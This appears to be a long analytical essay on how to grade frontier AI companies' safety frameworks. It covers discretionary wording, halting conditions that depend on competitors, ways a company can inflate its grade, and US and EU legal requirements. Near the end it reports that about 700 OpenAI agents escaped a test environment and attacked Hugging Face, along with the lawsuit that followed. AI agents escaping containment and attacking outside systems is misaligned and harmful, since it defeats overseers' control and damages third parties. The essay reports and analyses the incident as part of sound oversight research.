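Discretionary language is harder to notice when a detailed list follows it. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" for models at its High threshold, and that Google DeepMind lists measures its response "may include". A reader can easily remember the safeguards and forget that neither company promised to use them, so it helps to check the verb that governs a list before reading the items. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing, which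 is probably the most expensive step a framework can require.

A clause can have firm verbs and still lack a measurable trigger. In the definitions that METR reproduces, Microsoft rates a model High for weapons if it gives an expert "meaningful uplift" towards a novel threat, and Critical if the uplift is towards a "highly dangerous novel threat". Like Amazon's "material uplift", these definitions don't specify how much uplift is enough. They also don't specify when a novel threat becomes a highly dangerous one. An assessor can test such a threshold by asking two people to each name a result that would put a model just over it. If they name very different results and the text supports both, the company can choose between them too.

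Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of these risks is still developing. Many companies have made the same choice, and eight of the twelve frameworks score 10% or less for numerical thresholds.

### Safeguards that come later or depend on competitors

A company can also cover a listed element by promising to supply the details later. The lack of a deadline is the sign that such a promise is empty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has a threshold for models that would substantially help state weapons programmes. Anthropic expected such models to need its ASL-4 safeguards (it calls its successive sets of safeguards AI Safety Level Standards), and planned to explain what those were "in a future update". It did set a deadline, by promising to describe the safeguards before training or deploying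 any model that reached the threshold.

But a company can drop a promise before it has to keep it. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic stopped defining future safeguards as numbered levels. For its nearest equivalent threshold, on novel chemical and biological weapons, it now plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, while recommending that the industry adopt stronger ones. Anthropic says fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. An assessor who credited the company in 2025 for future safeguards would have credited safeguards it never specified.

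Other companies tie their safeguards to what competitors do. Meta sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model first, the threshold may not apply to Meta's model, because it no longer enables the scenario uniquely. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 that if a competitor lacked equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". An assessor can recognise these clauses by checking whether the company's obligation to act depends on more than facts about its own model.

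Clauses that set a company's threshold relative to its competitors can weaken without anyone editing them. If each company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs. Stelling and colleagues report this concern and the Frontier Model Forum's reply that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Both can be true, but an element check cannot help to weigh them because fixed and relative thresholds get the same tick.

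### Existing practices and undemanding items

Some documents describe what a company was already doing. METR noted that IBM's document summarizes its "existing AI governance practices", and left IBM out of its list of twelve companies, along with Samsung, whose framework covers AI on devices. A less careful checker could easily have ticked off several elements, since an ordinary governance document is likely to mention oversight, restrictions on use and periodic updates.

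An assessor can recognise a relabelled practice because it does not change when a model becomes more dangerous. Existing security can still protect a model very well. Amazon has the highest score for protecting model weights, 74%, partly because it names the encryption standards and key-management service it uses. The assessor still has to ask whether existing security would be enough for the next model, and what the company would add if it were not. METR does not accuse IBM or Samsung of presenting their documents misleadingly, and there is no reason to assume that they did.

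Sometimes the list is too loosely worded. Under paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy, companies need only explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved. Microsoft notes the "value of learning" from external review in its framework, while G42 commits to annual external audits. Stelling and colleagues give Microsoft 10% and G42 90% for external audit, but a checker using a loose version of paragraph VIII could mark the element as present for both.

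An assessor can find weak items by writing the least demanding answer that would satisfy each one. A company could satisfy paragraph VIII, for example, by saying that no outsiders are involved. A better item would require the company to name an outside body and state what it examines and who sees the results.

### Telling evasion from honest uncertainty

The most useful evidence is usually what the company will do while it is unsure. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised that if it could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds for misaligned models as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and sets no criteria for acceptable risk from such models. Both companies were open about what they did not know, but only Anthropic's clause required more caution as a result.

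Whether revisions add or remove detail is also informative. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework listed the evidence the company would use to monitor models after release, including attempted misuse and continued testing of safeguards. Version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring". If the company were learning which evidence mattered, it would more likely have replaced the list with a better one, though it may have moved the details to an internal document.

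Firm wording can also expose a company to fines. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. A lawyer might change "will" to "may" to reduce the risk of a fine, without expecting the company to behave any differently.

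None of this proves that the company meant to be evasive. To show that, an assessor would need drafts, emails or testimony showing that the company knew a safer commitment was feasible and chose the wording to avoid it. But the grade does not depend on intent, because a threshold that nobody can apply protects the public no better if the company was unsure than if it was evasive. The assessor can therefore mark the clause down without judging the motive.

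### xAI's removed thresholds

According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. This sequence looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

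xAI may have removed the limits because Grok 4 had breached them, although the draft's figures were only examples that xAI had not adopted as limits. xAI may also have decided that the tests were a poor measure of real danger. Stelling and colleagues do not allege a motive, and their evidence does not establish one.

An element check would miss the change. METR recorded capability thresholds as present in both xAI's draft and its final framework, which still relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. An assessor would have to compare the two texts to see what xAI had removed, and ask the company to explain the difference.

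### Halting conditions at Anthropic

Anthropic's halting conditions are the clearest example of an element that stays in a framework while its content changes, because the company publishes old versions and a changelog.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which said its safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. GovAI describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment.

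By version 2.2, the commitment was explicit. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, which is meant to stop most non-state attackers from stealing the weights, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. For a model it had already trained, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights.

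Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its halting commitments now depend on competitors, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out when they apply:

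| Situation once Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model | Commitment in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Delay as needed until Anthropic's own risk reduction at least matches theirs |
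| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | Anthropic uses its best judgement |

Anthropic left the gap in the third row deliberately, because it thinks that pausing alone could do harm in that situation. Competitive pressure would also be strongest then.

"Highly capable" also has a narrow meaning, covering only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model that crossed only the threshold for helping people make biological weapons would not trigger either delay commitment. Anthropic does promise to maintain protections for such a model, but Appendix A, which sets out the delay commitments, does not require the company to halt if those protections fail. Under version 2.2, by contrast, crossing a biological weapons threshold could lead to a pause in training.

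Anthropic writes that outside these situations it "would strongly consider pausing". It has mentioned this possibility since version 3.1, whose changes it describes as mostly clarifications.

Version 3.4 would still contain METR's element for halting development under the loose rule, because the policy discusses delaying development. It would also contain the element under the commitment rule, because Anthropic writes that it "will delay" in the first two situations. Only the definition rule might give a different result, because METR's definition makes no exception for what competitors do. An assessor using that rule could reasonably mark the element as absent or only partly present.

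A company can change a halting condition without editing the clause that states it. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, which made it easier to meet the standard that would end a pause. It reasoned that these insiders did not significantly affect the risks in question. In version 3.4, it revised the threshold for automated AI research, and with it the meaning of "highly capable". The threshold does not count as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress no faster. Anthropic says that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice, which is believable, since it has revised the definition twice since version 3.0. But an assessor who reads only the halting clause would miss both changes.

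### Anthropic's reasons and the objections to them

Anthropic describes the problem as one of collective action. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. When it published version 3.0, it wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

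In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the change, the person who led the rewrite adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on the post objects that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have said so directly in the policy.

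The reader has a point. Version 2.2 put the exception for competitors outside the section on pausing training, so someone who checked only that section would have thought the commitment unconditional. Anthropic's argument may well justify weakening the halting condition, but a grader should still record both the change and the reason. Stelling and colleagues give Anthropic credit for explaining itself at length, which Google DeepMind and xAI did not do when they revised their frameworks in 2025.

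### Halting conditions at other companies

The Future of Life Institute found the same retreat at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, with some companies citing conditions that depend on competitors. Its reviewers call this a "moving goalpost", and the Institute urges Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Readers therefore have reason to check the finding against the texts, though not to dismiss it.

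In the 2025 frameworks, a pledge could depend on competitors and still be counted as present. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its Critical threshold, but according to Stelling and colleagues, a clause also let it judge its safeguards against competitors' practices. Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, but a model met that threshold only if it would uniquely enable a threat. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 allowed it to consider competitors when deciding on deployment. METR recorded both halting conditions as present at all three companies.

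The Institute's reviewers may also have been thinking of wording from 2026. Before repeating their finding about any one company, an assessor should compare the old and new clauses, which is possible for Anthropic because versions of its policy are published.

Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. According to the Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But the companies would act only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms. The proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide when either condition was met.

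### Five tests for a clause

An assessor can ask five questions of any clause: what conduct would breach it, who decides, what triggers it, how soon the company must act, and what follows. The table applies them to Anthropic's promise in version 2.2 to pause training and its statement in version 3.4 that it "would strongly consider pausing".

| Test | Strong clause: pause training until ASL-3 security is in place | Weak clause: "would strongly consider pausing" |
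|---|---|---|
| What conduct would breach it? | Continuing to train a model of the stated capability without the required security | Failing to consider a pause, which outsiders could hardly ever establish |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and a separate trust | "We", with no procedure attached to the sentence |
| What triggers it? | Capability at least equal to that of a model needing ASL-3 security, measured by computing power adjusted for better algorithms | Nothing specific |
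| By when? | When monitoring during training finds that capability, though with no number of days | No time given |
| What follows? | Training stops until the security is in place and Anthropic has established that it is sufficient | Possibly a pause, of unknown length |

One weakness of the strong clause is that everyone who decides works for Anthropic. The company also said it might replace its measure of computing power, which it called an open research question, and outsiders could not have seen the measurements. But an employee who knew the facts could have said whether Anthropic was breaking its promise, and the policy let staff report a breach anonymously.

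The weak sentence causes no problem in its original context, where Anthropic uses it to make clear that its other commitments do not prevent the company from being more cautious. Anthropic does not present the sentence as a commitment, so an assessor who counted it as a halting condition would be making a mistake.

Many real clauses fall between these two. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead uses a firm verb and could be breached. But it applies only if Anthropic judges that there is "clear evidence" about competitors' unreleased models, and it ends when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. An outsider could establish a breach only in an extreme case, for example if the company publicly claimed a large lead and continued without arguing that the risk was contained.

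A quick version of the tests is to try to complete the sentence "The company broke this clause if, on a given date, it...". For version 2.2, the ending is "was training a model of this capability without this security". For NVIDIA's "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", the sentence has no natural ending. A checker who ticks a commitment only if they can complete the sentence will catch most discretionary language and many missing triggers. This takes a few extra minutes per clause.

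A clause is also less reliable if the company can easily change it. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes and promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect. It could therefore announce a weaker halting condition on the day the old one would have required a pause. A notice period of a few months would make even a modest commitment more reliable.

### What element lists still catch

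Element lists are still useful despite these weaknesses. They help find subjects that a company has left out altogether, which a grader absorbed in the quality of a long document can easily overlook. Nine of the twelve frameworks score 0% for committing to look for kinds of risk that the company has not yet identified, and the other three score no more than 10%. The companies have written almost nothing on this subject, so their wording hardly matters.

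A list also sets a minimum standard. A company with no capability thresholds cannot argue that a reader has misjudged them, and signatories of the Seoul commitments that published nothing cannot claim that their frameworks are merely concise. The standard may be low, but the assessor can raise it by rewriting weak items and requiring each commitment to pass the breach test.

The same check can show when a company has removed a commitment entirely. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's first framework, a beta version, included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing categories were almost certainly incomplete. They found no such commitment in the later version. A list with an item on unknown risks would have marked it present in the first version and absent in the later one, and anyone could have confirmed the change by searching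 the two documents.

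## How a company can raise its grade without reducing risk

A company can raise its grade without making its models safer, even though a careful grader would give low marks to most of the empty clauses that satisfy an element list. Companies have changed what they publish after a rating, but it is much harder to show that any of them did so only for the grade. Most of the ways of raising a grade without reducing risk are therefore best treated as possibilities that follow from how the grading methods work.

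### Writing to the criteria

Stelling and colleagues publish the item list for each of their 65 criteria and suggest how each company could score higher. Someone on a company's policy team can use this material to add a sentence wherever the framework lost marks. Graders often hope for this, because adopting a good suggestion improves the framework. But if the sentence describes something that is hard to do, the company may write it without doing it, which raises the grade without reducing risk.

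Stelling and colleagues want companies to state their risk tolerance, the amount of risk they are willing to accept, as a severity combined with a probability. All twelve companies score 0% for doing so fully in numbers. The example in the paper's glossary is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. A company could copy a line like that for every area of risk without being able to estimate the probability. If graders accepted it in full, a company with typical scores on the three criteria for defining a tolerance would gain about six percentage points overall, a third of the median total of 18%, even if it left its capability thresholds unchanged.

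A numerical tolerance would still have some value. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance makes later weakening visible, and outsiders could ask the company to show that a model stays within it. A grader should therefore ask for the reasoning that connects the tolerance to the thresholds. SaferAI gives this reasoning less than half the weight it gives to stating the tolerance.

Graders can also mistake detail for rigour. NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood multiplied by severity and by observability. Stelling and colleagues call this a sophisticated scoring framework and give NVIDIA 50% for prioritising risks, although they note that the formula does not seem to be connected to any risk scenario. xAI describes five steps in designing a biological or chemical weapon with AI, and Stelling and colleagues consider this the leading practice in the industry. It helps xAI come second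 for risk modelling, with 31%, but xAI says very little about what it would do about the danger and comes last for risk treatment, with 5%.

Amazon's security section fills nearly three pages. It scores 90% for how precisely Amazon defines its measures but only 50% for proof that they are sufficient. Publishing both scores is useful because a reader who saw only the combined 74% could not tell how much of it came from describing the measures precisely.

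A grader can test an added detail by asking whether deleting it would allow the company to do anything the framework currently rules out. If not, the detail does not constrain the company, though it may still inform readers.

### Easy points and the case of governance

Stelling and colleagues give each of their four dimensions a quarter of the total. The table shows how much a company with median scores would gain by copying the best provisions any company has published on each dimension.

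| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 13.75 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 8.25 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 7.75 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 5.5 |

If the company improved only its governance, its total would rise by about 14 points, from 18% to 32%. That would put it just behind second-placed OpenAI without any change to its own thresholds or safeguards. To gain as much from the parts of the framework that deal with thresholds and safeguards, it would have to copy every leading provision on both risk analysis and risk treatment. Google DeepMind scores only 12% for governance, so a new governance section would add almost 16 points to its total and move it ahead of Anthropic.

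Some of these points take little effort to earn. Naver's one line on board oversight contributes more than two of its ten points, because it scores 90% on a criterion worth 2.5% of the total. Making all of Amazon's thresholds measurable would add less than two points to Amazon's total. xAI gets 50% for "tone from the top", partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". There are easy points outside governance too. Cohere has the lowest total but the highest score for prioritising severe and probable risks, 75%, partly because it rates harms from low to very high.

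In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, companies without a safety framework received some credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer called "generic and used only as a reference". The index also judges information sharing partly by whether a company completed the Institute's own survey. Completing it gives graders useful evidence but does not make a model safer.

The extra 14 points for governance could still reflect a real reduction in risk. A board committee that can reverse a release might stop a dangerous model even if the written threshold is vague, and the vaguer the threshold, the more it matters who applies it. Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries separate the people who assess risks from those who make decisions, which helps prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety. Staff who can report anonymously might also tell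 the board about a test result that a manager had hidden.

Whether a new committee or auditor reduces risk depends largely on the rest of the framework. If a threshold is too high, a committee may apply it correctly and still approve a dangerous model. An auditor might then confirm that everyone followed the procedure. Anthropic scores 75% for external audit, although the reviews it promised cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Before giving full credit for a new committee or auditor, a grader should find out what it can refuse, what evidence it sees, and whether it has ever delayed or changed a release.

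### Promising too little or too much

Under GovAI's rubric, a company can easily score well on feasibility by promising only what it already does. Alaga and colleagues grade feasibility by asking whether the necessary science exists, whether others have already done what the framework requires, and whether the company has the skills and resources to do it.

Suppose a company promises to read the published research on AI risk before each release. It makes a well-qualified manager responsible, gives her plenty of time, links her bonus to compliance, and pays an auditor to check her reading log. This company could score very well on feasibility, compliance and empowerment, and fairly well on transparency and external scrutiny. But it has not promised to do anything about a dangerous model, and only its grades for credibility and robustness would reflect that.

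SaferAI has no criterion for feasibility, so a company can benefit from promising too much. It gets credit for a firm commitment as soon as it publishes one, but it may not have to act on the commitment until a model reaches the relevant threshold. If it revises its framework before then, it may get the credit without ever having to act. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessments may encourage "strong commitments made primarily for reputational benefit".

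Anthropic received credit for years for its commitment to pause, then made that commitment conditional on competitors. This order of events does not establish that the company was using a tactic. Anthropic also kept the commitment in its policy for more than two years and gave its reasons for the change.

A company can also choose which rating to quote, without changing its framework. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the index's history. Yet METR found that IBM had not published a framework for severe risks. Both findings can be correct, because the index measures how much companies disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. A customer who saw only the score might easily think IBM had an excellent safety framework.

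Other companies have a similar choice. Meta could quote its SaferAI score, which is one point above Google DeepMind's, and leave out its AI Lab Watch score, which is 15 points below. Anthropic could quote its B+ for information sharing in the July 2026 index but not its D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling far more capable systems. These examples are hypothetical, and none of the raters accuses the companies of quoting grades selectively. A reader who sees a flattering grade should check what it measures, when the rater gave it, and what other grades the company received.

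### Weaknesses on the graders' side

As with GovAI's tiers, neighbouring levels in the middle of SaferAI's scale are hard to tell apart. Moving from "partially addressed" to "moderately addressed" earns a company 25 points on a criterion, while moving from no mention to a bare mention earns 10. Polishing the text can therefore raise a company's grade most in the middle of the scale, where graders are least sure of their judgement.

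Appeals can also inflate grades. The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index sent companies their scores and let them object. This was fair and probably corrected some mistakes, but a company has little reason to object to a score that is too high. If only companies can appeal, corrections will mostly raise scores. A grader could balance this by asking a critic of each company to challenge its highest scores.

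Few people have the expertise to grade frameworks, so different assessments share people and material. Stein-Perlman, who wrote AI Lab Watch, also worked on the 2023 review of companies against the UK government's list. The Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's records of safety research and SaferAI's indicators. A company that writes its framework to meet SaferAI's criteria may therefore raise its grade from both SaferAI and the Institute.

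A company's reputation can also affect how graders read its text. A good reputation is some evidence about how a company will behave, so it can reasonably influence a grade for compliance, but it should not influence a grade for clarity.

Companies want to hire the same people who can grade them. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the 2025 transparency index, started a job at Google that October. Wan and colleagues state that they had finalised all scores by then, that he took no further part in the project, and that a co-author independently reviewed his contributions. This is a sensible way to handle the conflict, but graders in general may still one day want to work for a company they grade.

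SaferAI helped write G42's framework and later ranked it third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this involvement, and the ranking is not evidence that they favoured G42.

The problem would exist even if every score were fair. SaferAI's criteria come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, three of whom are also authors of the scoring study. A framework that SaferAI helped write is likely to meet those criteria. For example, G42 is the only company with a formal risk committee at management level and scores 90% for it, while nine of the others score 0%. Stelling and colleagues do not say which parts of G42's framework SaferAI worked on, so SaferAI may have had nothing to do with the committee.

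This tie also affects the standard for the other companies. Without G42's provisions, the peer ceiling for governance would fall from 75% to about 70%. The simplest remedy would be for someone unconnected to G42 or SaferAI to score G42's framework and publish the result next to SaferAI's.

Raters could also disclose their ties in a standard form. The Future of Life Institute already asks companies about financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependency between them and the outside organisations that test their models. Raters could answer the same questions about the companies they grade.

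### What companies have done after a rating

Stelling and colleagues write that research suggests companies often respond to public evaluation. They cite four works, none of them about AI companies. Three concern corporate reputation or the shaming of offenders, and the fourth, evidently cited by mistake, is a study of contraceptive use among adolescents in Nigeria. The transparency index provides better evidence, because its team has scored AI companies three times.

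The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the second edition, the team asked companies to submit reports, and fourteen did. On average, they disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company that appeared in both editions disclosed something new. About half the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer came from new information. Some companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, while others merely clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data. Companies published more information when a rater asked them to, but the higher scores do not show that their models became less dangerous.

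Companies' response to a rating can evidently fade. In 2025, the average score fell back to about 41. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The averages are not directly comparable because the team changed how it gathered information in 2024, then changed the indicators and added companies in 2025. Some of the rise came from giving companies a new way to disclose information, and the new indicators may explain some of the fall. AI21 Labs' withdrawal of particular facts is therefore stronger evidence than the change in the average.

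The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that the team scored in 2025 all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. If they are right, public grades may discourage the worst behaviour without leading companies to compete for the best grades.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers safety more directly. The table compares some of the advice in its December 2025 edition with its findings in July 2026.

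| Company | Advice in December 2025 | Finding in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Complete the Institute's survey | Meta completed it |
| Meta | Clarify who decides on development and deployment | The framework gives the board no power over deployment |
| Anthropic | Replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones | The Institute repeated the advice |
| OpenAI | Make thresholds measurable | The Institute repeated the advice |
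| Google DeepMind | Define measurable criteria for thresholds | The Institute repeated the advice |
| xAI | Define procedures for acting on signs of risk | No procedure links thresholds to deployment decisions |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | Publish a safety framework | Neither has published one |

Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+ after it completed the survey. xAI's fell from C to D after it stopped answering the survey. The survey is one of ten indicators in that domain, so it probably explains only part of each change. Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy soon and had done so by July.

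On this evidence, companies did some of the easy things and left most of the hard ones undone. They may have been trying to raise their grades with little effort, but there are other explanations. They may also have lacked time, since only seven months passed between the Institute's two cutoff dates for evidence, and developing a measurable threshold takes much longer than answering a survey. Neither index shows that a company rewrote its safety framework to raise its grade.

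### Countermeasures and what they cost

Publishing the reasons for each score takes a lot of work and shows companies which wording earns marks. It is usually still worth doing, because it lets outsiders notice graders' mistakes, such as an overly generous score for Naver's board.

Using several independent graders reduces the influence of any one person's employer, friendships or admiration for a company, but this is difficult to arrange with so few experts. More graders also won't help if the same impressive text misleads them all. Removing company names before grading might reduce the effect of reputation, although a phrase such as "Critical Capability Level" would still identify Google DeepMind.

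The most direct remedy for easy points is a minimum grade for effectiveness. Using SaferAI's figures, a grader could cap each company's total at the average of its scores for risk analysis and risk treatment, which cover thresholds and safeguards. A median company that copied only its peers' governance would then get 19% instead of 32%. Anthropic would fall from 34% to 31% and G42 from 24% to 21%, while OpenAI would keep its 33% and take first place.

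Under the cap, a company that set up an excellent board committee might get no credit for it in its total until its thresholds improved, and better thresholds may require methods that nobody has developed yet. Publishing the governance score separately would solve part of this problem. A cap also fails if graders can be misled about effectiveness itself. For example, the copied risk tolerance could add about 25 points to a company's score for risk analysis and raise the cap by almost 13.

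Comparing versions of a framework is the best defence against a company that promises much and weakens its promises later. A grader could also withhold full marks for a commitment until the company has kept it when doing so hurt its business. But if graders penalise a company every time it drops or weakens a commitment, companies may avoid ambitious promises or keep commitments that have turned out to be mistakes. It is better to lower the grade only when a change leaves the public less protected.

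Changing the criteria makes it harder for companies to prepare for them, but it also makes it harder to measure change over time. The 2025 transparency index's new indicators fit the industry better, but they make it difficult to say how much less transparent companies have become. Stelling and colleagues keep their method fixed so that they can track progress, which also gives companies a fixed target.

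Withholding the criteria altogether would be worse than publishing them. Companies acting in good faith would not know what to improve, outsiders could not check the grades, and any company that learned the criteria privately would have an advantage. A reasonable compromise is for graders to publish all the criteria, but choose a few commitments at random each year and ask every company for evidence on them. Companies could not then rely on wording alone, because they would not know in advance which commitments they would have to support. Graders without a right to see internal documents can still ask for evidence and publish the names of companies that refuse.

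## Which method suits regulators, outside raters and auditors

A regulator can use a checklist to apply some provisions of the American state laws on safety frameworks and the European Union's code of practice, but other provisions require a grader's judgement or access to the company's records.

### What the laws require

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

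The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, mitigations, assessment by third parties, the security of unreleased model weights, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models. This is a list of elements, with a low standard for each. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company could probably satisfy the item on third parties by explaining that it decides case by case whether to use any.

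The duty to comply is potentially much stronger. Once a company publishes a promise in its framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. But the duty's strength depends on what the company chose to promise. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given outsiders a regular way to check compliance.

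The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also has conditions about quality. Companies that sign it have to define measurable risk tiers, so a threshold such as "material uplift" should not be enough without some way to measure it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to evaluate models. Someone has to judge whether a tier is measurable and whether an evaluator is adequately qualified.

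New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq, also requires a framework. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same wording on third-party assessment as California's law, but adds annual independent audits from 2028. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first law in the United States to require third-party safety auditors.

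| Provision | What it tests | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: describe the approach to ten matters | Presence | The framework |
| SB 53: publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Presence | Both versions and their dates |
| EU code: define measurable risk tiers | Quality | An attempt to apply each tier to test results |
| EU code: use adequately qualified independent evaluators | Quality and adherence | The evaluators' credentials and proof that they did the work |
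| SB 53: comply with the framework | Adherence | Test records, dates and decisions |
| SB 53: make no materially false statement about compliance | Adherence | The statement and any records that contradict it |
| SB 315: have a third party audit compliance each year | Adherence | The audit report and the evidence behind it |

Only the provisions from the European code test quality directly. California requires a company to justify changes to its framework but sets no standard for a good justification, and the company can publish a change up to 30 days after making it. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a company meets the law's requirements, so a company could pass the audit with thresholds that are too high.

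### Why enforcement favours checks for presence

An official can easily prove that an element is missing by searching the framework, asking the company to point to the passage, and showing the result to a court. The company can make the same check beforehand, which is only fair if a violation may cost it $1 million. A fine for a framework that deserved a D for credibility would be much harder to defend, because SB 53 sets no minimum grade and two qualified experts might disagree about the right one.

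Officials have to establish what a promise meant before they can prove that a company broke it. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that had reached OpenAI's threshold for high cybersecurity risk. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had given a narrower interpretation in the safety report it released with the model.

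An element check would have recorded the safeguards as present. But a checker who tried to write down what would breach the clause would have had to ask whether high cybersecurity risk was enough to trigger the safeguards, and would have found the ambiguity before it mattered. The dispute continued in July, when, according to a later report by Fortune (2026), some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for models it uses internally on a large scale.

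A precise legal list can also leave out important events. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without causing injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake. It resulted partly from a compromise in which legislators amending the bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause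 harm.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack in November under broader state laws. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still matter to the case, because the Unfair Competition Law also forbids unlawful business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. Bonta has yet to prove his allegations in court.

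The choice of law also affects which remedies the state can obtain. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. But he is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, while SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty if a company breaks its framework.

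### Rule-based and goal-based duties

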